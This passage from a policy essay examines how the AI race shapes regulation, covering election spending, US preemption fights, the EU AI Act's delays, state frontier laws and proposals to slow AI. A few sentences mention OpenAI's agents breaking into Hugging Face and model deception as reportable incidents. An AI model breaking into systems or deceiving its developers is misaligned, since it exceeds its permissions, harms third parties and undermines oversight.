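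Events since have been consistent with the prediction, but a forecast of fragmentation with some cooperation is hard to prove wrong. The threat to move also seems weaker for AI than for copyright. A frontier developer needs huge data centres, which it can't relocate quickly, and the EU's AI Act can apply to a company anywhere if its system affects the European market. A company can still threaten to withhold its product, as Apple and Meta did with some AI models in Europe. Laws tied to the market also may not cover a model that a company trains abroad and uses only internally, even if it is as dangerous as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

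### Money in elections

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on American elections through super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two opposing networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

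Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that it not use the money for elections. Dario Amodei personally gave the Public First network $1 million.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the networks spent $21.3 million on the race, or 42% of their total spending on primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future wanted to keep supporters of regulation out of that seat, it failed. It may still have warned other legislators that they could face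 similar opposition if they write an AI law, but that effect would be much harder to measure.

The money had little effect in November's general election. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and Sledge links this caution to public anger over data centres and jobs. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that most of the AI and cryptocurrency industries' money in competitive races went to losing candidates, although the candidates their super PACs backed in safe races all won. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

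Candidates also won votes by opposing the industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, and cites estimates that $60 million was spent on them. Tech Oversight campaigns for stricter rules, so it has a reason to stress the trend, but the election results are consistent with it. On election night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

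These results count against the idea that the industry can simply buy weak regulation. But election spending is only the visible part of its influence, and private lobbying over a bill's wording may matter more. The industry is also divided, with people at OpenAI and Anthropic funding opposite sides.

### The fight over federal preemption

Federal preemption means that a national law overrides state laws. It can set a floor, which lets states pass stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The American dispute is mostly about ceilings, which weaken regulation only if the federal rules are weaker than the state rules they replace.

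In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, with no federal safety rules in exchange. Supporters said that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. After Republicans tried again in November, President Trump acted without Congress by signing an executive order in December.

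The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened some states' federal broadband money. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal preemption move since the order. The order didn't deter the states much, and six months later they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

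Congress then turned to proposals that offered something in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Three years is ten doublings at METR's latest rate, so models could have changed drastically while state laws were overridden.

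Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Such a standard could be stricter than most states' laws and still stop a state from going further.

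Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Once they take control on 3 January 2027, they can stop a ban on state AI laws that puts nothing in their place. But Trump can veto new restrictions, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Until the two sides agree on something, the existing state laws stand unless a court strikes them down.

Both sides are preparing for that negotiation. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes a debate among Senate Democrats over how to put safeguards in place quickly. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes the threat of a veto will produce light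 rules that deal with the main concerns. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible.

Democrats will also gain the power to subpoena witnesses and documents. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists AI companies among the subjects lawmakers plan to investigate. Subpoenas could make officials less dependent on what companies choose to tell them, even if no bill passes.

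### How much of the weakness comes from the race?

Governments in the same race have regulated AI very differently. China has had binding national rules for generative AI since August 2023, and the European Union has passed its AI Act, but the US Congress has passed nothing comparable. All three fear falling behind, so that fear can't explain the difference.

American institutions explain more of the weakness in regulation than the race does. Congress has failed to pass not only safety rules but also preemption of state laws, even though the race is an argument for preemption. It has also never passed a general privacy law, despite decades of debate, most of it before the current race. Because Congress finds it hard to pass any law, it will leave gaps in regulation whatever the companies do.

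Some people who cite the race would probably oppose the same rules anyway, for ideological or other reasons. Cato would presumably favour light regulation even if China had no AI industry. The argument about China also predates the race that followed ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

A lack of public support is a poor explanation for weak AI regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But it is easy to agree with a pollster, and people who want guardrails may disagree about every specific rule. Some of the delay also reflects genuine uncertainty about how large the risks are and which rules would reduce them.

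The race explains more about why governments weaken the rules they write than why they fail to write any. China is the most useful case because its leaders face no contested elections or hostile legislature, yet they still loosened their 2023 rules to support the industry. Outsiders can't see the internal debate, so the motive is partly a guess. The race probably matters most between countries, where each government fears a binding limit would restrain it more than its rival.

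In the United States, the race seems to me a secondary cause of the lack of a federal law and a stronger cause of the campaign against state laws. Next year should bring better evidence. If Congress passes safety rules and Trump vetoes them because of China, the race will have mattered at the decisive step, though it will still be hard to know whether he would have signed them without it.

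## How the same race can produce rules that are too heavy or badly aimed

People who complain about over-regulation may mean that a rule costs more than it is worth, that it burdens the wrong firms or uses of AI, or that different places have conflicting rules. A rule can have one of these problems without the others. A yearly safety audit might prevent far more harm than it costs but still apply to a start-up that creates none of the risk. Ten state laws might each be worth having but together waste a company's money by making it file ten versions of the same report.

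A race between companies could cause each of these problems in a different way. A sudden release can push legislators to write rules before anyone has estimated the costs, because doing nothing about a product that millions of people already use looks negligent. A leading company may support expensive requirements that its smaller rivals can't afford. And if fear of losing the race stops a national legislature from acting, states may fill the gap with separate rules, which would lead to over-regulation at the state level.

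### How a fixed cost can protect a large firm

Suppose a rule makes every AI developer spend $2 million a year on documents, tests and compliance staff, whatever its size. Before the rule, a small firm and a large one both keep 20% of their sales as profit.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Profit before the rule | $2 million | $2 billion |
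| Cost of the rule as a share of sales | 20% | 0.02% |
| Profit after the rule | $0 | $1.998 billion |

The small firm now has little reason to stay in business, and investors have little reason to fund another like it. Economists call such a cost a barrier to entry. The cost is minor for the large firm, which may even come out ahead. If the small firm closes and all its customers move to the large one, the extra $10 million in sales brings $2 million in profit, which covers the cost of the rule. If two small firms close, the large firm earns $2 million more than it did before the rule.

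The gain shrinks when there are several large firms, because each pays the full cost but gets only some of the new customers. With these numbers, the large firms profit from the rule only if more small firms close than there are large ones. With five large developers, at least six small ones would have to close. An exemption for small firms would remove the advantage.

### How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act

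The EU's AI Act mainly sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses in areas like education and law enforcement, and requires little or nothing for most others. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, since the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. The Commission's original proposal had no specific provisions on them, as Madiega (2023) noted in *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that the proposal, at more than 100 pages, never uses the words "large language model" or "generative".

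ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which surprised legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). This is the usual explanation for why the Parliament adopted a text in June with duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) notes that these duties applied regardless of a model's risk category. France, Germany and other member states resisted in the autumn, and negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December after a 36-hour session.

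ChatGPT made the question urgent, but the work had already started. Member states were discussing a French draft on general-purpose systems in May 2022, as Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Czech government, which chaired the Council next, wanted high-risk general-purpose systems to meet all the ordinary high-risk duties. The final deal was hardly rushed either, since it came more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

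Under the compromise, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give instructions to companies that build on the model, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) lists an exemption for free and open-source models, whose providers have only the copyright and training-data duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, as *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

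### What the Act costs

Little evidence exists on the cost of compliance, and most of it concerns high-risk uses instead of frontier models. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Jordan Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, gives €29,300 per system per year. Both figures are predictions, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet and nobody has been able to measure what full compliance costs.

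Even with an accurate cost figure, whether the Act over-regulates would depend on how widely each system is used and how much harm the duties prevent. At €29,300 a year, a system that screens 10,000 job applicants costs its provider about €3 per applicant, a modest price if the duties prevent much discrimination. A specialist medical tool used on 100 patients a year would cost €293 per patient, and a hospital might go without it. Because the cost applies to each system, a start-up with one popular product can cope better than a large company with a niche one. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from the app developers' trade group ACT, called the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. That complaint is reasonable, since most start-ups don't have a popular product.

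### Delay and simplification

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. This is how the Act stood in early December:

| Part of the Act | Original start | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | In force, with new bans since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
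| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Missing technical standards caused much of the delay. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply, but without a standard it has to work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" requires. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for high-risk standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. Legislators concede in the text of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that late standards and late national authorities made the burden "heavier than expected".

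The Omnibus also fixes some of the Act's badly aimed rules. Under the old definition of a "safety component", an AI feature that only made a machine more convenient risked counting as high-risk. The new definition covers features meant to prevent or reduce danger. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems whose failure would endanger people still qualify. Companies somewhat too big to count as small also get simpler paperwork and lower caps on penalties. But the EU tightened the Act in one respect, by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

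ACT welcomed the changes, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks they are mostly cosmetic. She had already argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and she objects that the EU has only given itself more time. Her criticism is persuasive, since a duty that costs too much in 2026 will probably still cost too much in December 2027 unless the new standards make it cheaper to meet.

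The delay counts against the claim that the race caused over-regulation. The EU postponed the high-risk duties, whose basic design dates from the 2021 proposal, but kept the rules for general-purpose models, which it wrote under pressure after ChatGPT's release. If a sudden release had produced the worst rules, legislators would probably have retreated from those first. Competition seems to have done more to prompt the delay than to create the original burden. Raposo describes how politicians presented the Omnibus as a way of "protecting Europe's competitiveness".

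### Three American state laws

With no federal law on frontier models, three states have passed their own. California's SB 53, the narrower bill that the governor signed in September 2025, was the model for the others. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version, based on the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), in March 2026. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* summarises.

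All three require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In California and New York, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

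| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Notable extra duties | Whistleblower protection | Registration with the state | Yearly independent audit, whistleblower protection |
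| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A separate maximum for later violations |

In California and New York, developers have only 24 hours to report an incident that puts lives in immediate danger.

### Do the thresholds protect small firms?

SB 53's thresholds mostly protect smaller companies from the cost of compliance itself. A start-up that builds an app on another company's model has no duties under the law. A developer that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million only has to publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about risk. If the full duties cost $2 million a year, as in the invented example, they would take at most 0.4% of a covered company's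 revenue. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the full duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

The thresholds have two weaknesses. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue takes on all the duties at once, although this matters less than it would for a firm of ten people. The more serious weakness is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with billions from investors and few customers would be exempt from most of SB 53 even if it trained the most dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law.

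The EU set its computing threshold ten times lower and has no revenue test for models with systemic risk, so its rules can cover such a laboratory. They can also cover a small company that has trained one large model and has no legal department. Setting any threshold means trading the risk of missing such laboratories against the risk of overburdening small companies.

The American laws are easier to criticize as too light. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the full duties. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside tests designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the duty to report would probably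 have depended on how lawyers read the deception clause.

### Do the state laws conflict?

Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws conflict. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to form a de facto national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are fair, but rules can differ without conflicting. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. A conflict would arise if one state required a disclosure that another prohibited, but the main duties of these three laws don't appear to do that.

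The state laws have also become more alike. New York's amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. Having three laws therefore probably adds little cost for a company with over $500 million in revenue, although the cost could grow if dozens of states wrote their own. Audits are the most likely source of trouble, because two states with different standards could make a company pay for the same work twice.

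State laws on other uses of AI vary more, but some are older than the race. California restricted undisclosed bots in sales and elections in 2018, and Illinois regulated AI in video job interviews in 2019. States pass different laws on many subjects, whether or not companies are racing.

### When leading firms support regulation

Reactions to SB 53 are some evidence of what the companies wanted. Anthropic backed the bill, while two technology trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, lists three more business groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, as opposed unless legislators amended it.

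There is reason to suspect Anthropic's motives. According to the law's own text, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A company loses little when the state requires what it already does, and it gains if competitors have to catch up. Supporting safety laws also helps a company that markets itself as the careful choice.

SB 53 is poorly suited to shutting out small firms, though, because it exempts them from nearly all of its duties. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A company trying to build a barrier to entry would have wanted a lower threshold and more expensive duties. If SB 53 gives Anthropic an advantage, it is probably over large rivals with weaker safety practices. Seeking that advantage may be self-interested,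 but a race to the top is supposed to reward companies for safer practices.

Most of the industry's effort has gone into opposing costly rules. *AI Foundation Models Explained* (2023), from the industry association CCIA Europe, objected to the duties that the European Parliament wanted to put on model developers and endorsed a focus on high-risk uses instead. This suited the companies that build models, because duties on uses fall largely on the businesses that apply the models, many of which are much smaller. Opposing a rule can therefore be as self-serving as supporting one, and can do as much to move the burden onto small firms.

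None of this proves what Anthropic's leaders intended. Better evidence would be their position on a rule that would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, such as a limit on computing power set just below what its next training run would use.

### The race or the Collingridge dilemma?

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that could make regulation fail even without a race. Early in a technology's life, a government can still change its course easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Rules therefore tend to be badly aimed if they come early and weak if they come late.

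Bryan and Teodoridis give an example of the early kind of mistake, though they don't mention Collingridge. Engineers in the 1950s were studying dozens of types of nuclear reactor. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission would accept applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules favoured the same designs. Light-water reactors became dominant worldwide, even though experts at the time did not consider them the most promising type for safety or efficiency. A race may still have been a cause, since reactor makers were competing and the Cold War gave governments a reason to hurry.

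The history of AI law gives Collingridge more support. The EU's 2021 proposal left out language models because they were not yet an obvious public concern, and this was before ChatGPT set off the present race. The EU then added to the burden by being slow with its standards. In the United States, state laws differ mostly because the system is federal and Congress struggles to pass anything. The race may have contributed most clearly to badly aimed rules through the pressure ChatGPT put on the Parliament in 2023, and the final compromise reserved the strictest duties for the most capable models.

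Still, a race can make the dilemma worse. Suppose officials need three years to learn what a technology does, and companies need six years to make it too entrenched to change easily. Officials then have three years to write a well-informed rule that still works. If a race halves the time to entrenchment, they have none. Secrecy between rivals also lengthens the time officials need to learn. Officials become more likely to regulate too early or too late, although the race is not the original cause of either mistake.

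Under-regulation can be a cause of the race as well as a result of it. Bryan and Teodoridis argue that when companies can profit from a breakthrough without paying for the harm it does, they race to market regardless of safety. Bryan and Teodoridis would mainly hold companies liable for damage afterwards, and would restrict in advance only specific harms that officials can foresee and prevent. This approach avoids many badly aimed rules, but it works poorly for a disaster that costs more than the company responsible is worth.

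The race therefore explains weak rules better than it explains heavy or badly aimed ones. It is a cause of weak rules, especially where governments fear falling behind another country. Heavy or badly aimed rules come more from ignorance and slow institutions, and competition has lately pushed legislators to loosen such rules. A slowdown would give officials more time to learn, but it wouldn't make standards bodies meet their deadlines.

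We could better judge whether officials' ignorance or the pace of the race does more to produce bad rules if only one of them changed at a time. If companies disclosed much more while racing as before, and the rules improved, ignorance would have been the main problem. If companies slowed down without disclosing more, and the rules improved, the pace would have mattered more. Lobbying records could also help by showing how often officials changed a draft rule because a company warned that it would fall behind a named rival.

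SB 53 may soon provide a small test of why rules end up badly aimed. Legislators dropped the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers, again to meet opponents' concerns, and instead asked California's Department of Technology for yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027. If the department finds a definition out of date and legislators promptly correct it, they mainly lacked information. The race will be the better explanation if they leave the definition alone because companies warn that changing it would benefit China or a rival laboratory.

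## What slowing down means, and whether it is the first step toward ethical AI

Officials might write better rules for AI if they had more time to learn about it, but whether a slowdown gives them that time depends on what it slows. Some proposals would stop the training of larger models, while others would only keep finished models from the public. The "slow AI" movement is mostly about how people design and use AI systems.

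### Six kinds of slowdown

| Kind | What slows | Who has to slow down | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A defined activity, such as training models above a certain size | Every developer capable of it | A date |
| Conditional pause | A defined activity, while a stated danger lasts | Developers who meet the condition | Evidence that the danger is under control |
| Limit on the rate of improvement | Growth in capability, or in the compute behind each new model | Frontier developers | Nothing fixed, though officials could raise the limit as safety work catches up |
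| Delay in release only | Public access to a finished model | The developer's sales side, but not its researchers | A test result or the company's own decision |
| Ban on superintelligence | Work on AI that would outperform all people at most cognitive tasks | Everyone | Scientific agreement that it is safe, plus public support |
| Slow AI | Decisions that people make with AI, and the design of AI systems | Designers, employers and users | Nothing, because its supporters want it to last |

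A pause slows AI progress more at first, but a rate limit delays it more in the long run. By METR's measure, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in about 22 months. With a six-month pause it would take 28 months, and with a limit that doubled the doubling time it would take 45. After the first six months, however, the horizon would still be 27 hours under the pause, compared with 48 under the limit and 86 with neither. A pause is therefore more useful in an emergency, and a limit is more useful for work that takes years.

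Few pauses would stop all AI development. If a pause covers only large training runs, researchers can keep improving their methods and companies can keep buying chips, so the next run will produce a more capable model. If half of normal progress continues during a six-month pause, the pause delays the most advanced models by only three months.

A conditional pause also depends on someone noticing the danger. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says that safe development relies on progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development when necessary. A conditional pause needs all three, because developers have to evaluate risk well enough to know when to stop, have enough restraint to do it, and make enough progress in safety to start again. Evaluation may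 be the weakest part. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May 2026 but did not understand them until July, so a pause that depended on their judgment would have started too late.

### Two hard cases

A company that trains a model and keeps it private has not necessarily slowed down, because its most capable systems may be improving as fast as before, or even faster, while the public sees nothing new. Outsiders get time to prepare only if the company tells them what is coming, as Anthropic and OpenAI partly did with the flaws in internet encryption.

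A company that can't get enough chips makes slower progress, though not by choice. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, would count this as slowing down. Her definition in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) covers any general fall in the speed of progress, for example because funding declines. It also covers moving effort from riskier to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until people can be confident they are safe. This definition is useful for predicting when dangerous systems will arrive, because a chip shortage delays them just as a promise to slow down does.

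Intention matters more for ethics, because a company that slows down only for lack of chips has no plan for the extra time. It may even do less safety work, since monitoring also uses compute. If the company would start training as soon as a large shipment of chips arrived, it was only waiting for them. A government that restricts chips to slow AI is different, because it has chosen the slowdown even though the company has not.

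### How the demand changed between 2021 and 2025

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models needed to keep growing. They described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. They worried about the environmental impact of large models, the prejudices in text taken from the internet, and fluent writing that nobody was accountable for.

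They recommended careful planning. Researchers would document their training data and collect only as much as they could document. They would hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. Before designing a system, they would also ask the people it might affect what they valued. They wrote that "all of these approaches take time" and work best before researchers become too committed to change course. They wanted the field to move away from ever larger models but did not propose a pause with a defined start and end.

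Slow AI grew out of similar concerns. Skuse traces it in *Slow AI* to a 2020 manifesto by Jeremy Crampton, a professor at Newcastle University, who urged people to ask whether AI was the best solution to a problem and to develop it with local communities. After Google dismissed her, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), partly to do research this way. Alex Hanna of DAIR, quoted in UMBC's *Timnit Gebru Is Building a Slow AI Movement* (2022), said she was thinking less about precaution than about "developing technology that works for people".

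Other supporters focus on how people use AI. Kozlowska wrote *Slow AI and The Culture of Speed* (2021) as a sociologist on Microsoft's ethics and society team, which Microsoft later cut. Her main example is an Amazon system that tracked warehouse workers' productivity and could generate dismissals without a supervisor's input. She suggests that such a system should wait while a person interprets the result, consults others and then confirms or overrides it. She also suggests "speed bumps" for people about to give away personal data.

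Slow AI in this sense has little to do with how fast companies develop frontier models. A warehouse can require a manager to review every dismissal while OpenAI trains its next model as fast as it can, and a pause in training would not help a worker whom an existing system has marked for dismissal. Gebru's ideas would affect frontier development more. In AI Now Institute's *Frugal AI*, she criticises the industry's pursuit of "one giant model" and argues for specific tools for specific purposes. Developers who agreed with her would have little reason to build frontier models.

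In December 2022 Grace complained that people who feared human extinction from AI were willing to attempt extremely hard technical work but dismissed slowing down as impossible. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and some genetic research, for safety or ethical reasons. She also doubted that AI development had to be a race, and used a simple game to explain why. A player who builds AI loses 1 unit. If anyone builds it, there is some chance that everybody loses 10. If the world survives and only one player has built it, that player takes 10 from the other.

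Grace works through the game with a 50% chance of disaster, where each player does best to copy the other. With the same payoffs, a player does better to build if the chance is below 45% and not to build if it is above 90%, whatever the rival does. The payoffs are invented, as Grace says, so these percentages can't be applied directly. She argues that a player who believes the danger is very high has no reason to race, even if the rival races.

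German Bender (not Emily Bender) argued for slowing down in Social Europe two months later. He thought that any decision to stop or restrict a system would first need extensive democratic debate, because people would otherwise resent losing tools that others abroad could still use. He compared this with the EU's data protection law, which many people dislike despite its benefits.

The best-known demand followed in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, imposed by governments if the developers did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety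 protocols for outsiders to audit. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and The Anh Han, whose models helped to found the study of AI races.

The letter was vague about what would end the pause. It said developers should have to show that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the only period it named was six months. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute accepted that the necessary work would take longer. It hoped the pause would build political will, and gave the example of biologists who halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA until scientists agreed on rules at a conference at Asilomar in 1975. Their pause had a clearer end point than the one the letter proposed. The AI laboratories did not pause, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025.

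In October 2025 the institute published a shorter and more far-reaching demand, reproduced in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories from both left and right in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In September 2026, lawmakers in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

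The prohibition has conditions for lifting it, so it is closer to a conditional pause than to a permanent ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The main difficulty is the definition, because a developer needs to know before training whether a model will outperform all people at most cognitive tasks, and nobody can test that until the model exists. A law would need an earlier warning sign, such as the amount of compute or how much of a company's research AI does by itself.

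### The ethical argument, step by step

These demands have different aims, but together they suggest an argument for putting slowness first:

1. Ethical development needs testing, public deliberation and a voice for the people it affects.
2. These things take time.
3. The race removes the time.
4. Therefore slowing down comes first.

Few people in the debate would reject the first statement outright, but they disagree about who should be heard. The Future of Life Institute objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that academics who depend on industry money should not make them either. They wanted to hear from immigrants whom AI systems monitor at borders, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI models, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers.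 A pause in which laboratories consulted only safety experts would not meet this demand.

The second statement is true, but extra staff can sometimes make up for a lack of time. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and a thorough review takes five. With one review team, the first review ends five months after its model is finished, the seventh ends eleven months after its model is finished, and the backlog keeps growing. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such unfinished checks "review debt". A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still end a month after the company had finished the next model. Unless extra staff can also shorten each review, the company has to delay the next model if it wants to learn from the current one's review before finishing it.

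Public deliberation is harder to speed up. The EU took about 32 months to get from the Commission's proposal for the AI Act to a political agreement. Even if progress were half as fast as METR's latest rate, models' time horizons would double more than four times in that period. A modest slowdown could give a company time to finish its tests, but legislatures would still fall behind. Lawmakers would need either a much longer delay or rules that adjust without a new law.

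The evidence for the third statement is mixed. Executives at Microsoft told their ethics team that slowing down was unwelcome, but OpenAI's failures before the break-in at Hugging Face also had ordinary causes, such as poor communication between teams. Gebru and colleagues blame the profit motive, which is broader than the race. A company with no rivals would have time for ethics but might still skip a consultation to save money.

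Even if all three statements are true, the conclusion does not follow from them. If ethical work takes time, a law that requires it will slow development without anyone ordering a slowdown first, which is why Grace includes such requirements in her definition. German Bender's warning raises another problem. If a slowdown needs public debate to be legitimate, some of the deliberation it is supposed to make possible has to happen before it starts.

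### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Some measures can work before AI development slows, so slowing down is not the first step in the sense that everything else depends on it. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, during a period of very fast progress, and the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect in December. Slowing down is more plausibly necessary for checks that are useful only if they end before the next model exists, but that take longer than the gap between models.

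Slowing down is not enough to make AI development ethical, although calling it the first step could also be read that way. None of the main statements makes that claim. If a company is short of chips, its models improve more slowly, but that does not help the people whose data it took or whom its products harm. A company could also spend a pause improving its sales instead of addressing these harms.

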